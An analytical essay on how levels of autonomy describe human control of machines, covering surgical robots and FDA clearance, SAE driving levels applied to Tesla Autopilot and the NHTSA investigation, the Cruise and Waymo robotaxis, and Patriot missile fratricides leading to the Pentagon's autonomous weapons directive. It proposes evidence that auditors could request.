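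Such differences would be expensive if a regulator tied its demands to the levels. The FDA cleared 44 of the 49 robots through the 510(k) route, which requires the manufacturer to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which is much stricter. Lee and colleagues report speculation that robots at levels 4 and 5 might need it too. Yang and colleagues cite a survey in which bringing a device to market cost about $31 million on average through 510(k) and $94 million with premarket approval. If levels 4 and 5 did require premarket approval, a manufacturer of bone-milling robots could save about $63 million, going by those averages, by having them rated level 3.

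### Four functions in IEC TR 60601-4-1

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2017), which writes standards for electrical equipment, published technical report TR 60601-4-1 to guide manufacturers of medical equipment that has some "degree of autonomy". According to Nagy and Haidegger (2022), in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, the report instead recommends describing that degree through four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. An auditor can then ask whether the surgeon or the machine performs each function. The answers below follow from Lee and colleagues' descriptions of three robots and their levels.

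| Robot and job | Generates options | Selects | Executes | Monitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| da Vinci, moving instruments | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon, through the robot | Surgeon |
| AquaBeam, removing prostate tissue | Surgeon | Surgeon | Robot | Robot and surgeon |
| TSolution One, milling bone | Software | Surgeon | Robot | Robot and surgeon |

AquaBeam and the TSolution One differ only in who generates the plan, although their ratings of levels 2 and 3 suggest a larger difference. During the cutting, when a mistake would injure the patient, both divide the work between surgeon and robot in the same way. The table also shows that the surgeon's position changes during an operation. With the TSolution One, the surgeon is in the loop for the plan and on the loop for the milling.

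Even if each of the four functions belonged entirely to the surgeon or entirely to the machine, there would be 16 possible combinations, so six levels have to omit or merge some of them. Lee and colleagues used the same four functions to define their levels, then reported one number per robot.

They criticise the IEC's report for considering only technical metrics and neglecting how people and robots interact. This seems too harsh, because the IEC describes the report as guidance on risk management and on usability engineering, which is the work of making equipment safe for people to use. A better criticism is that the report doesn't settle on one method. Its published contents list includes an annex of example methods for classifying the degree of autonomy. If a manufacturer says only that it followed TR 60601-4-1, an auditor therefore can't tell which method it used.

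### Clearances and experiments in 2025 and 2026

Most new surgical robots in American hospitals join the many already at level 1. Singh (2026) reported in *J&J enters US robotic surgery market after device gets marketing authorization* that the FDA approved Medtronic's Hugo in 2025 and authorised Johnson & Johnson's Ottava for several upper-abdominal operations in July 2026. Surgeons control both from consoles. With just these two added to level 1, 955 of the 1,275 pairs of robots, or 75 percent, are tied.

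In *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*, Nordqvist (2026) reports that researchers have shown a robot can complete a complex procedure on experimental tissue. This is strong evidence that robots can do more than the cleared ones are allowed to do, but weaker evidence of how well a robot would operate on a living patient, who breathes and bleeds. In August 2026, ARPA-H, a US health research agency, announced up to $175.3 million over five years for autonomous surgical robots, including some that treat strokes from inside the blood vessels.

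In another experiment, surgeons at the University of California San Diego used humanoid robots to remove gallbladders from live animals, as New Atlas reported in *Teleoperated humanoid robots complete first-ever live surgery*. In one operation, two humanoids worked without a human assistant at the table. But surgeons controlled the robots throughout, so the robots belong at level 0 on Yang and colleagues' scale and level 1 on Lee and colleagues'.

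The FDA does not appear to use either scale to regulate surgical robots. Lee and colleagues found that the agency treated all of them as moderate-risk devices, whatever their level of autonomy. Since 2015 it has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices", to emphasise that the surgeon controls them directly and continuously, though that description fits poorly with a robot that mills bone while the surgeon watches.

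In September 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit before selling surgical robots. Its subjects include delays in the system, control of the instruments' movement, labelling and training (Kelly, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*, 2026). The draft covers teleoperated systems under a practitioner's direct control or supervision and excludes autonomous robots, according to Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026). It also excludes robots whose console is outside the operating room. The draft therefore divides robots by autonomy into two groups instead of six levels, and some robots are near the boundary. The TSolution One works under supervision, which suggests that the draft covers it, but it also mills bone by itself, which suggests that the draft excludes it.

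The FDA scheduled a public workshop on autonomous and remotely operated medical robots for 2 and 3 December 2026, with terminology on the agenda, according to its notice *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026). The agency has already floated a two-axis scheme for a different class of products, medical devices that use generative AI. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) explains that one axis has four grades of activity, from giving information without directing anyone to acting with full autonomy, while the other rates the consequences of a wrong output. Applied to surgery, the second axis would rate Senhance's camera and AquaBeam's water jet differently. The boundaries between grades on the first axis would still be uncertain, and Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes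 that the FDA thinks two of the grades may lie on a continuum. In the EU, manufacturers may have to assess a surgical robot's AI functions one by one, according to Sidley's *The EU AI Act's Machinery Exemption*.

### Stopping a robot during an operation

Human control of robots at levels 2 and 3 depends heavily on a check before cutting starts. Lee and colleagues explain that the surgeon reviews the automated actions or plans and decides which ones the robot should execute, so the surgeon can veto them. Once the robot is cutting, the surgeon needs a different kind of override. Lee and colleagues' summary of the seven robots above level 1 lists features, specialties and clearance dates but not stop controls, so a hospital that knows a robot's level still has to find out how to stop it.

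An auditor who records only that a surgical robot has a foot pedal misses how the pedal works, and two controls with the same name can work in opposite ways. With one kind of pedal, the robot moves only while the surgeon holds it down, so the robot stops if the surgeon steps back or faints. With another, the robot stops only when the surgeon presses the pedal, so the surgeon has to notice the problem and find the pedal first.

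A force limit stops or slows the tool when resistance exceeds a set value, without waiting for a person. This works well when the tool jams against something hard, but it may not help if a bone cutter slips into soft tissue, where resistance falls. A virtual boundary can catch that error because it depends on position, but only if the robot's record of the patient's position is accurate. If the leg has shifted by 4 millimetres since staff aligned the plan with the bone, the boundary is off by 4 millimetres.

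Whether a surgeon can stop the tool in time depends on its speed, its distance from whatever it must not touch, and the combined delay of the surgeon and the machine. In an invented example, a cutter is moving toward a nerve 3 millimetres away, the surgeon takes 1 second to notice the problem and press stop, and the robot takes another 0.2 seconds to halt. If the cutter keeps its full speed until it halts, it will reach the nerve at any speed of 2.5 millimetres per second or more.

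| Cutter speed | Extra delay | Total time to stop | Distance travelled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mm per second | None | 1.2 seconds | 2.4 mm | Stops 0.6 mm short of the nerve |
| 4 mm per second | None | 1.2 seconds | 4.8 mm | Cuts 1.8 mm too far |
| 2 mm per second | 0.4 seconds, surgeon in another city | 1.6 seconds | 3.2 mm | Cuts 0.2 mm too far |

The robot's level is the same in all three rows. In the first, the surgeon is on the loop. In the other two, the surgeon is out of the loop for this hazard, despite watching the screen and having a working stop button. An auditor could measure the two delays on a plastic bone and compare them with the speeds and safety margins in the surgical plan. The surgeon's delay should be measured in a test where the surgeon doesn't know when the fault will occur.

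Stopping the tool does not end the emergency, because the patient is still under anaesthetic with an open wound. Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Humans in Surgery Automation*, warn that a robot that loses power during an operation could injure or kill the patient. An arm that holds its position may be safe while the patient is still, but it could tear tissue if the patient moves. A pause is useful only if the arm then does what is safe at that moment, and staff need to know beforehand what it will do.

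The last resort is conversion to manual surgery, in which staff move the robot out of the way and a surgeon finishes the operation by hand. This takes far longer than pressing a button, so it can save an operation after a fault but cannot prevent a cut that is about to happen. It also requires a surgeon who can still operate by hand. Yang and colleagues warn that basic surgical skills may decline as robots take over more of the work, which would make this override less reliable. If the surgeon is at a console in another city, someone in the operating room needs those skills.

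## Driving levels applied to Tesla Autopilot and to robotaxis

Yang and colleagues followed the car industry when they numbered surgical robots from 0 to 5. The industry's scale is J3016, a standard from SAE International, an association of engineers. The edition in use appears to be the April 2021 edition, which the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) still cited in May 2024. Open Road Law Blog's *SAE updates J3016 standard for automated driving systems with more clarity* (2021) explains that this edition kept the six levels of the 2018 edition and clarified concepts that readers had often misunderstood. One of these was the difference between levels 3 and 4, according to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), which also mentions new terms for remote support.

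Four questions separate the levels.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed? | Who watches the road? | Who takes over on failure? | Under which operating conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | System does one, driver does the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
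| 3, conditional automation | System | System | A person, when the system asks | Limited |
| 4, high automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full automation | System | System | System | Wherever a person could drive |

The largest step is from level 2 to level 3. At both levels, the car may steer, accelerate and brake for an hour without help. But a level 2 driver has to notice whatever the car misses, while a level 3 car has to detect its own difficulties and request help in time. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) states that the system performs the complete driving task from level 3 upwards. In terms of human control, a level 2 driver is on the loop, while a level 4 passenger is out of the loop and may be asleep on the back seat.

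Levels 4 and 5 differ only in operating conditions. A driverless shuttle that circles one car park at walking pace and a robotaxi that covers a whole city at night can both be level 4, so an auditor cannot distinguish them by level alone.

### Who assigns the level

The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it designed the system to do, and no laboratory measures it. A prototype robotaxi is level 4 if its developer means it to work without a driver, even if a test driver takes the wheel every few minutes. A car that drives its owner to work every day without correction is still level 2 if the manufacturer says the owner must supervise. To a pedestrian, the level 2 car would seem to drive about as well as the robotaxi, or better.

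Under J3016, a driver who stops watching a level 2 car is still its driver but is neglecting that role. The level describes what the driver is supposed to do, so it stays at 2 even if the driver falls asleep.

Two level 2 systems can therefore perform very differently. Suppose one needs a correction every 5 miles and another every 5,000. The second drives much better, but it may be harder to supervise, because experiments have found that people monitor reliable automation poorly. The scale also leaves out some equipment that affects safety. SAE International excludes systems that only warn the driver of hazards, and notes that cars of any level may have crash avoidance features.

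### Autopilot and the check on the driver

Tesla's Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which keeps a set speed and a distance from the car ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. NHTSA (2022) treated Autopilot as level 2 in its requests to the company, and NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) notes that Tesla itself described the system as level 2. A level 2 system depends on an attentive driver, so the control that most needed an audit was Autopilot's check that the driver was paying attention. Before 2024, this check worked mainly by sensing force on the steering wheel, which can indicate that the driver's hands are on the wheel but not that the driver is watching the road.

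NHTSA began its inquiry in August 2021, after 11 crashes at emergency scenes marked by warning lights, flares or cones. In June 2022 it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, EA22-002, which it closed in April 2024. Its investigators reviewed 956 crashes and set aside 489 because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use or the crash was otherwise unrelated. The other 467 fell into three types.

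| Type of crash | Crashes | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Frontal | 211 | The car hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or soften it |
| Loss of traction | 145 | The car slid off a wet or slippery road with Autosteer on |
| Unintended override | 111 | The driver's own steering switched Autosteer off, apparently without the driver noticing |

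NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) attributes 14 deaths to the frontal crashes. For 109 of these crashes, investigators could work out how long the hazard would have been visible to somebody watching the road. It was visible for at least 10 seconds in 19 crashes, for 5 to 10 seconds in 40, for 2 to 5 seconds in 42 and for less than 2 seconds in 8. The driver had at least 5 seconds in more than half of the 109 crashes, and a car at 110 kilometres per hour covers about 150 metres in that time.

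Investigators also had records of the driver's reaction in 135 incidents. In 82 percent of them, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and in 78 percent the same was true of steering. Drivers who braked in time mostly avoided a crash and so never entered the sample, which means these percentages cannot show how common inattention was among all Autopilot users. The visibility times are better evidence because they show that many of these drivers had time to react but didn't.

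The most important finding for an auditor is that drivers could pass Tesla's engagement check without watching the road. According to NHTSA, the drivers crashed even though they had met Tesla's criteria for staying engaged. The check worked as Tesla had designed it, so a document review would have found a driver monitoring system that met its specification.

The 111 unintended overrides show a different weakness. A driver who turned the wheel hard enough cancelled Autosteer, but cruise control kept the car at speed. In the 55 cases that investigators studied in detail, 43 cars crashed less than 5 seconds after the override. The override failed because drivers had taken over the steering without knowing it, even though the design gave them priority over the program and required no special button. Autopilot also resisted small corrections and then switched Autosteer off, which could discourage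 drivers from steering at all. The competing systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed lane centring automatically.

Those competitors' systems were also level 2, and none of the differences NHTSA found between them and Tesla's affects the level. NHTSA compared how much each system would do, how easily drivers could switch it on and how well it kept them engaged. It concluded that Tesla was an outlier in pairing a permissive system with a weak check on the driver. It also criticised the name "Autopilot"; other companies preferred words such as "assist".

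NHTSA did not determine whether Autopilot crashed more often than similar systems. Tesla learned of crashes mostly when an airbag or a similar device fired, and in 2021 airbags deployed in only 18 percent of the crashes that police reported. Many competitors relied on customers to report crashes, so their counts could not be reliably compared with Tesla's. The agency had sound reason to base its defect finding on the circumstances of the crashes, but it did not establish how large the problem was per mile.

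### The recall and the query into it

Tesla filed a recall in December 2023 covering 2,031,220 cars. In the filing, it conceded that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis but carried out the recall voluntarily, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). The remedy was a five-part software update, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes.

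| Problem | Tesla's remedy |
|---|---|
| Drivers switched off Autosteer without noticing | An optional setting that also switches off cruise control, so that the car slows noticeably |
| Drivers used Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks as the car approaches traffic controls |
| Drivers stopped paying attention as soon as Autopilot was on | Closer monitoring in the first moments |
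| Drivers drifted away from the task | A one-week suspension of Autopilot after repeated forced shutdowns |
| Drivers could miss the alerts | Larger text, placed higher on the screen (Model 3 and Model Y only) |

On the day it closed the investigation, the agency opened another into whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) gives the reasons, which included crashes in updated cars and the agency's own preliminary tests. When staff at its test centre covered the cabin camera, they found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. The first part of the remedy was off by default in the recalled cars, and a driver who had turned it on could turn it off again, even while driving. Tesla had also released other updates, including one to reduce hydroplaning crashes, without making them part of the recall.

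By then NHTSA knew of 20 crashes in cars that had the update: nine frontal, six from loss of traction and five after an unintended override. That is fewer than five a month over the four and a half months after the recall. NHTSA's supplementary analysis found 216 crashes of the same three types in the year to August 2023, or about 18 a month. The drop may mean very little, because the 20 came from a preliminary count and cars received the update at different times. A fair comparison needs the miles that cars drove on Autopilot with and without the update, which NHTSA asked Tesla to provide week by week.

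Tesla's first answer is not public. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024) records that the company claimed confidentiality for all of it. Before Tesla answered, Philip Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told the Associated Press that the agency's letter showed the recall had done little to solve the problem, according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*. His conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence, because the test with a covered camera showed no improvement in one condition and the agency had yet to evaluate most of the remedy.

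By January 2026, 2,007,492 of the recalled cars, or 98.8 percent, had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This is an excellent delivery rate, but it doesn't measure how many drivers look at the road. The result of the query is less clear. Money Talks News' *Tesla Model Y Probe Ends. What It Means for Buyers, Stock Prices* (2026) omits it from a list of open federal investigations in April 2026, and a Digital Trends timeline that runs to October records its opening but no outcome.

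### From Autopilot to Full Self-Driving

Since January 2026, new Teslas have come with cruise control only, and buyers must pay for the highway steering that was once standard, according to Electrek's *Tesla cuts standard Autopilot, paywalls basic safety feature behind FSD subscription* (2026). That steering is now part of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which can also obey traffic signals and change lanes. Full Self-Driving still needs an attentive driver, so it is level 2, like Autopilot. When an owner moves from Autopilot to Full Self-Driving, the car takes on many more tasks, but an auditor who tracked only the level would record no change.

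Findings about Autopilot do not automatically apply to Full Self-Driving, which NHTSA is investigating separately. In one investigation, covering about 3.2 million cars, the agency is examining whether the system recognises when glare, dust or similar conditions blind its cameras, and whether it warns the driver. NHTSA had counted nine relevant crashes, one fatal, when it upgraded that investigation in March 2026. Another investigation concerns manoeuvres that may break traffic law. In its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), the agency set out to assess how well the software detects and responds to signals, signs and lane markings.

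Tesla's check on driver attention remains in doubt. Since 2024 it has relied mainly on a cabin camera that follows the driver's face and eyes. Digital Trends reports that, according to Tesla's manual, this monitoring does not activate if something covers the camera, if the light is poor, or if sunglasses or a hat hide the eyes. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) describes a congressman's letter citing 43 videos of people who appear to be asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas. The videos suggest that the check can fail in ordinary use, but they can't show how often this happens, because people chose which ones to post. An auditor could easily test the check by wearing sunglasses.

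In October 2026, a Tesla drove through a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on. Investigators have not confirmed that the system was active, but they may be able to tell from the car's logs.

Outsiders often lack such logs. Carmakers have to report crashes in which a level 2 system was on within 30 seconds of impact. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counts 236 such reports from Tesla for July 2026, up from 135 in March. The rise may partly reflect more driving with the system on, since the count doesn't include mileage. Four of the July crashes were fatal, and in the public versions of those reports Tesla had blacked out the crash description, the software version and the entry on whether the system's operating conditions included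 that road. Without the last two, outsiders can't tell which system crashed or whether it should have been running there.

### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

A robotaxi has no driver to monitor it, so any human control comes from an office. Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, ran level 4 robotaxis in San Francisco. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in the next lane hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but ran her over, then stopped. It then started moving again to pull over to the side of the road and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching a little over 7 miles per hour.

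Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and published the firm's report in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. According to the analysis, the car moved the second time because its software detected the collision but misclassified it as a side impact, after which it was programmed to move out of traffic. The software briefly detected the woman's legs in the view of one camera but did not then classify or track her. The car stopped for good only when one of its wheels began to turn abnormally, which the software treated as a fault in the car.

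Pulling over is often the right thing to do after a minor bump, because a stationary car in a traffic lane is a hazard. Cruise's engineers had therefore given the car two possible safe states, stopping where it was and stopping at the kerb, and a rule for choosing between them. The rule depended on knowing where the collision had occurred and whether anyone was under the car. In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would remain stopped after such a collision.

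The software moved the car without any input from remote staff. At the highest speed the car reached, the 20 feet would have taken about 2 seconds, so the actual time was only somewhat longer. The first video clips sent to the remote assistance centre showed the collision but not the dragging, and the car had stopped before anyone there could have understood the situation. The company employed these staff to help when a car was in difficulty, but they were out of the loop during the dragging.

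If the car had needed a person's approval to move after any contact with a pedestrian, it would have stayed still until somebody checked. It would also have blocked traffic after many harmless bumps, which is presumably why the engineers preferred to let it move. An auditor could have found the rule that let the car move before the accident by asking what the car does in the first 10 seconds after a collision and who can prevent it.

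The aftermath shows that regulators may not get complete evidence from a company. In meetings with regulators, Cruise employees tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and did not mention the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the accident. NHTSA later fined Cruise $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports.

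### Waymo's remote staff

Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator in the United States, also runs its cars at level 4. In a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, it disclosed that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any one time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. Roughly half of the assistants worked in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. A separate team in the United States handled collisions and other emergencies.

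Waymo says its assistants answer queries from the car and suggest what it might do, but don't steer it. The software remains in control and can reject a suggestion. This is remote assistance in the strict sense, and it gives people less power than the term "remote operator" implies. If the software misjudges a situation with high confidence, nothing triggers a request for help.

Waymo's staffing limits how much remote help its cars can get. Seventy people can give 70 × 3,600 = 252,000 seconds of attention in an hour. If all 3,000 cars are on the road and each assistant helps one car at a time, that is an average of 84 seconds per car, or 2.3 percent of the time. A car could use its 84 seconds on one long problem or eight short questions, or it could need no help all day. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said in November 2023 that his company's cars received remote help 2 to 4 percent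 of the time. Waymo's staffing would allow a figure at the lower end of that range or one close to zero, and Level 4 covers both.

Waymo also disclosed typical network delays of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. The distance matters less than one might think from the public attention, which went mostly to the Philippines. Suppose an assistant could brake the car and needed 1 second to notice a hazard. With a delay of 250 milliseconds each way, a car moving at 50 kilometres per hour would travel for 1.5 seconds, or about 21 metres, before the command arrived. With an assistant at an American centre, it would travel about 18 metres, which is still too far to save a child who runs out 10 metres ahead.

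Once a car has stopped to wait for advice, the time a person takes to answer matters, and a quarter of a second is irrelevant. The wait can grow quickly when many cars ask at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars treated dark traffic lights as four-way stops, and some asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests delayed the answers, and stationary cars added to the congestion. An average response time from an ordinary week would not have predicted these delays.

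### Roles, not grades of safety

Engineers who work with J3016 would object that this criticism faults the standard for not grading safety, which it never claimed to do. J3016 defines the levels to allocate roles, so that a carmaker, a driver and a court would agree on who was supposed to be watching the road. On this reading, a level 4 rating does not imply that a car is safer than one rated level 2.

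The objection is correct, and the Autopilot investigation shows how useful an allocation of roles can be. By calling Autopilot level 2, Tesla had accepted that the driver must supervise all the time. NHTSA could therefore judge whether the controls were good enough for a system that needs constant supervision, and it found that in certain circumstances they weren't. If Tesla had described Autopilot only as "medium autonomy", the agency would first have had to argue about what the driver was supposed to do.

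A J3016 level assumes that the driver will perform a certain role, but the company chooses the level and can assign a demanding role to someone who is unlikely to perform it. The standard also offers little help with robotaxis. At level 4 it assigns the driving and the response to failure to the system, so the level stays the same however many people work in the remote centre and however often they help. An auditor should therefore record the level, the edition of the standard and who assigned the level, and then look for evidence that each party does what the level assumes.

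### Evidence to request instead

NHTSA's May 2024 letter to Tesla is a good starting point for an auditor's request for information, since many of its 17 numbered parts would suit any robot with a supervisor. For each crash, NHTSA asks which software the car was running, how many attention warnings the driver had received, how long before impact the last one came, and whether it was visible, audible or both. It also asks how Tesla tested each part of the remedy on human participants, whether the company predicted how many crashes the change would prevent, and what the cabin camera contributes when the driver does not share its data. Another question is how Tesla finds out about crashes, which an auditor needs to know before trusting any crash count.

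The table adapts these requests and adds what the two robotaxi companies' experience suggests.

| What the auditor needs to know | Car with a supervising driver | Robotaxi with remote staff |
|---|---|---|
| Where the system may run | Roads and weather in which the software can be on, compared with those the manual recommends | The approved area and weather, and what the car does when conditions change during a trip |
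| How often people help | Corrections, warnings and forced shutdowns per 1,000 miles | Requests for help per 1,000 miles, sorted by cause |
| Whether a person is ready | Tests with sunglasses, a covered camera and a driver who looks away | Waiting time for an answer, including the slowest 1 percent and the busiest hour |
| What a person can do | What happens to speed and steering after each kind of override | Every command that staff can send, and whether the car can refuse it |
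| What happens after a collision | Whether the system switches off, slows or continues | Whether the car can move again before a person has looked, tested with a dummy under it |
| Whether a fix worked | Crashes and miles with and without the fix, by software version | The same, plus a repeat of the test that the car failed |

Some of these figures can be interpreted only alongside others. A fall in requests for help might mean that the software has improved, or that an update has made the car more likely to proceed without help when uncertain. To tell which, the auditor needs a sample of situations in which the car did not request help, including some in which it should have. The most important such situation for the Cruise car lasted a few seconds.

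Getting access to the evidence will often be the hardest part of an audit. NHTSA could threaten Tesla with penalties of up to $27,168 per violation per day for an incomplete answer, yet the public saw none of Tesla's first response. An auditor hired by an insurer or a city cannot impose fines, so the right to raw logs, unedited video and unannounced tests has to be in the contract before the cars arrive.

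## Weapons classed by function instead of level

Soldiers supervised largely automatic machines decades before Tesla drivers did. In 1984 the US Army fielded Patriot, an air defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles at them. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), written by an Army psychologist with a long career in air defence, describes Patriot's two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only when an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Sheridan and Verplank's levels 5 and 6 differ in much the same way. Patriot's designers took the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there were no friendly aircraft to hit. The Army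 at first told units not to use the automatic mode, but that changed in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to work through each step of an engagement.

### The Tornado and the F/A-18

The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March 2003. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on the Patriot crew's display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The battery sent an electronic "friend or foe" query, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The Tornado's equipment had a fault and did not reply, and the crew launched a missile.

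The missing reply was also one of the signs Patriot's computer used to identify hostile missiles, so it gave the crew no independent reason to believe the symbol. Other information might have helped, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They also lacked a wider picture of the airspace and the codes for a second type of friend-or-foe query. The inquiry lists "autonomous" operation among the contributory factors, meaning that the battery was cut off, not that the computer fired by itself.

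According to the inquiry, a person launched the missile, so the crew were in the loop. They could have saved the Tornado by doing nothing, since the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice at recognising false alarms.

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. Units stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby. The table is based on Hawley's description.

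| Mode | Launchers | What happens when the computer identifies a ballistic missile |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Standby | No launch |
| Semi-automatic | Ready | The system waits for an operator to authorise a launch |
| Automatic | Standby | No launch |
| Automatic | Ready | The system launches unless an operator stops it |

On 2 April, the displays showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the error to radar interference. The officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The order moved the batteries from the third row of the table to the fourth, and a launcher fired.

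The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports US Central Command's different version, in which the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley's version is more convincing because it explains how an order to prepare could have the effect of an order to fire. Central Command does add that two batteries reported the supposed missile within seconds of each other, which made everybody more confident. But two batteries of the same type can easily make the same mistake, so the second report was weaker evidence than it seemed.

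Operators can abort a Patriot missile in flight, so they had a veto even after launch. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer who had not used it. Hawley thought this unfair, and Central Command said it would not punish anybody. Neither source gives the time available for that veto.

### What the investigators blamed

Central Command blamed the loss of the Tornado on the aircraft's failed friend-or-foe equipment and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry also blamed Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles. Programmers had based the criteria on missiles available anywhere in the world instead of on the known threat from Iraq, so a descending Tornado could fit the criteria.

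The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, partly blamed the way Patriot operated. The system was largely automatic, and crews were trained to trust its software. That would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. The board recommended giving operators more control.

Patriot mistakenly shot down two aircraft in 41,000 flights, an error rate of about 0.005 percent, and by that measure the crews' trust was reasonable. But it fired on only 11 targets, the nine missiles and two aircraft, so 18 percent of its targets were friendly, which made that trust dangerous. A crew deciding whether to fire needs the second figure. An auditor who saw only the first might have called the system extremely reliable.

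*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) looks further back, to how the Pentagon bought the software. The contractor, Raytheon, worked in fixed stages and did most of its testing with operators at the end, when it was no longer practical to change the basic design. Researchers on an Army project that set out to study the alertness of Patriot crews came to a similar conclusion and warned against blaming operators too much. Excessive trust may also have been a cause, and people in experiments also trust automation too much. But an audit confined to the crew's last minute would miss decisions made years earlier.

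### Why the Defense Science Board rejected levels

The Defense Science Board returned to the subject of automation in 2012 with *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, which advised the Pentagon to abandon levels of autonomy. The board's task force thought that the armed forces were using too little autonomy and that levels were one of the obstacles to using more.

The task force had reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of autonomy levels and found them unhelpful to designers for three reasons. The studies focused on the computer rather than its cooperation with the operator. They implied that a vehicle stays at one level for a whole mission, although the division of work changes between take-off, search and landing. And they gave the vehicle a single level at each moment, although it may be steering itself while a person makes every decision about its weapons. The task force also complained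 that the armed services had spent time and money reconciling competing definitions. Some services had turned Sheridan's levels into a development plan, with each level as a milestone.

The task force proposed examining a design from three angles instead of using levels. The first is the chain of command, which covers the tasks the computer performs for the vehicle's operator, the team leader and the mission commander. The second is the mission timeline, from planning to recovery. The third is a list of five trade-offs, such as the one between the best performance in expected situations and resilience in unexpected ones.

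The F/A-18 case shows how this could help an auditor. The auditor would learn from the chain of command that an officer at headquarters gave an order whose effect depended on a mode set at the batteries, and from the timeline that people lost their power of approval when the batteries changed from standby to ready. The auditor could learn neither fact from a grade of "high autonomy".

But the framework is harder to use than a scale. It was a draft for designers and had no pass/fail criteria, and two auditors could fill many pages without being able to compare their results. The task force also reassured commanders that people supervise every autonomous system to some degree, but people were also supervising Patriot in 2003 when it killed the three airmen.

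### Directive 3000.09

Four months later, the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive sorts weapons mainly by one function, selecting targets. The table summarises the definitions in the 2023 edition, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*.

| Class | Who selects the targets | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | The operator, who picks individual targets or a specific group | Decide what the weapon engages |
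| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon, once somebody has activated it | Stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage |
| Other autonomous | The weapon, once somebody has activated it | The definition requires no means of stopping it |

A "specific group" could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a certain model. By these definitions, Patriot seems to be semi-autonomous in semi-automatic mode and operator-supervised in automatic mode. A weapon with both modes counts as autonomous for approval.

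The directive requires that all these weapons be designed to let their commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment." More concretely, a weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its operators intended, or else break off or ask for further input. Its controls must show clearly which actions the operator must perform and which the weapon will perform. In the F/A-18 case, a display reading "ready: will fire automatically" might have been enough.

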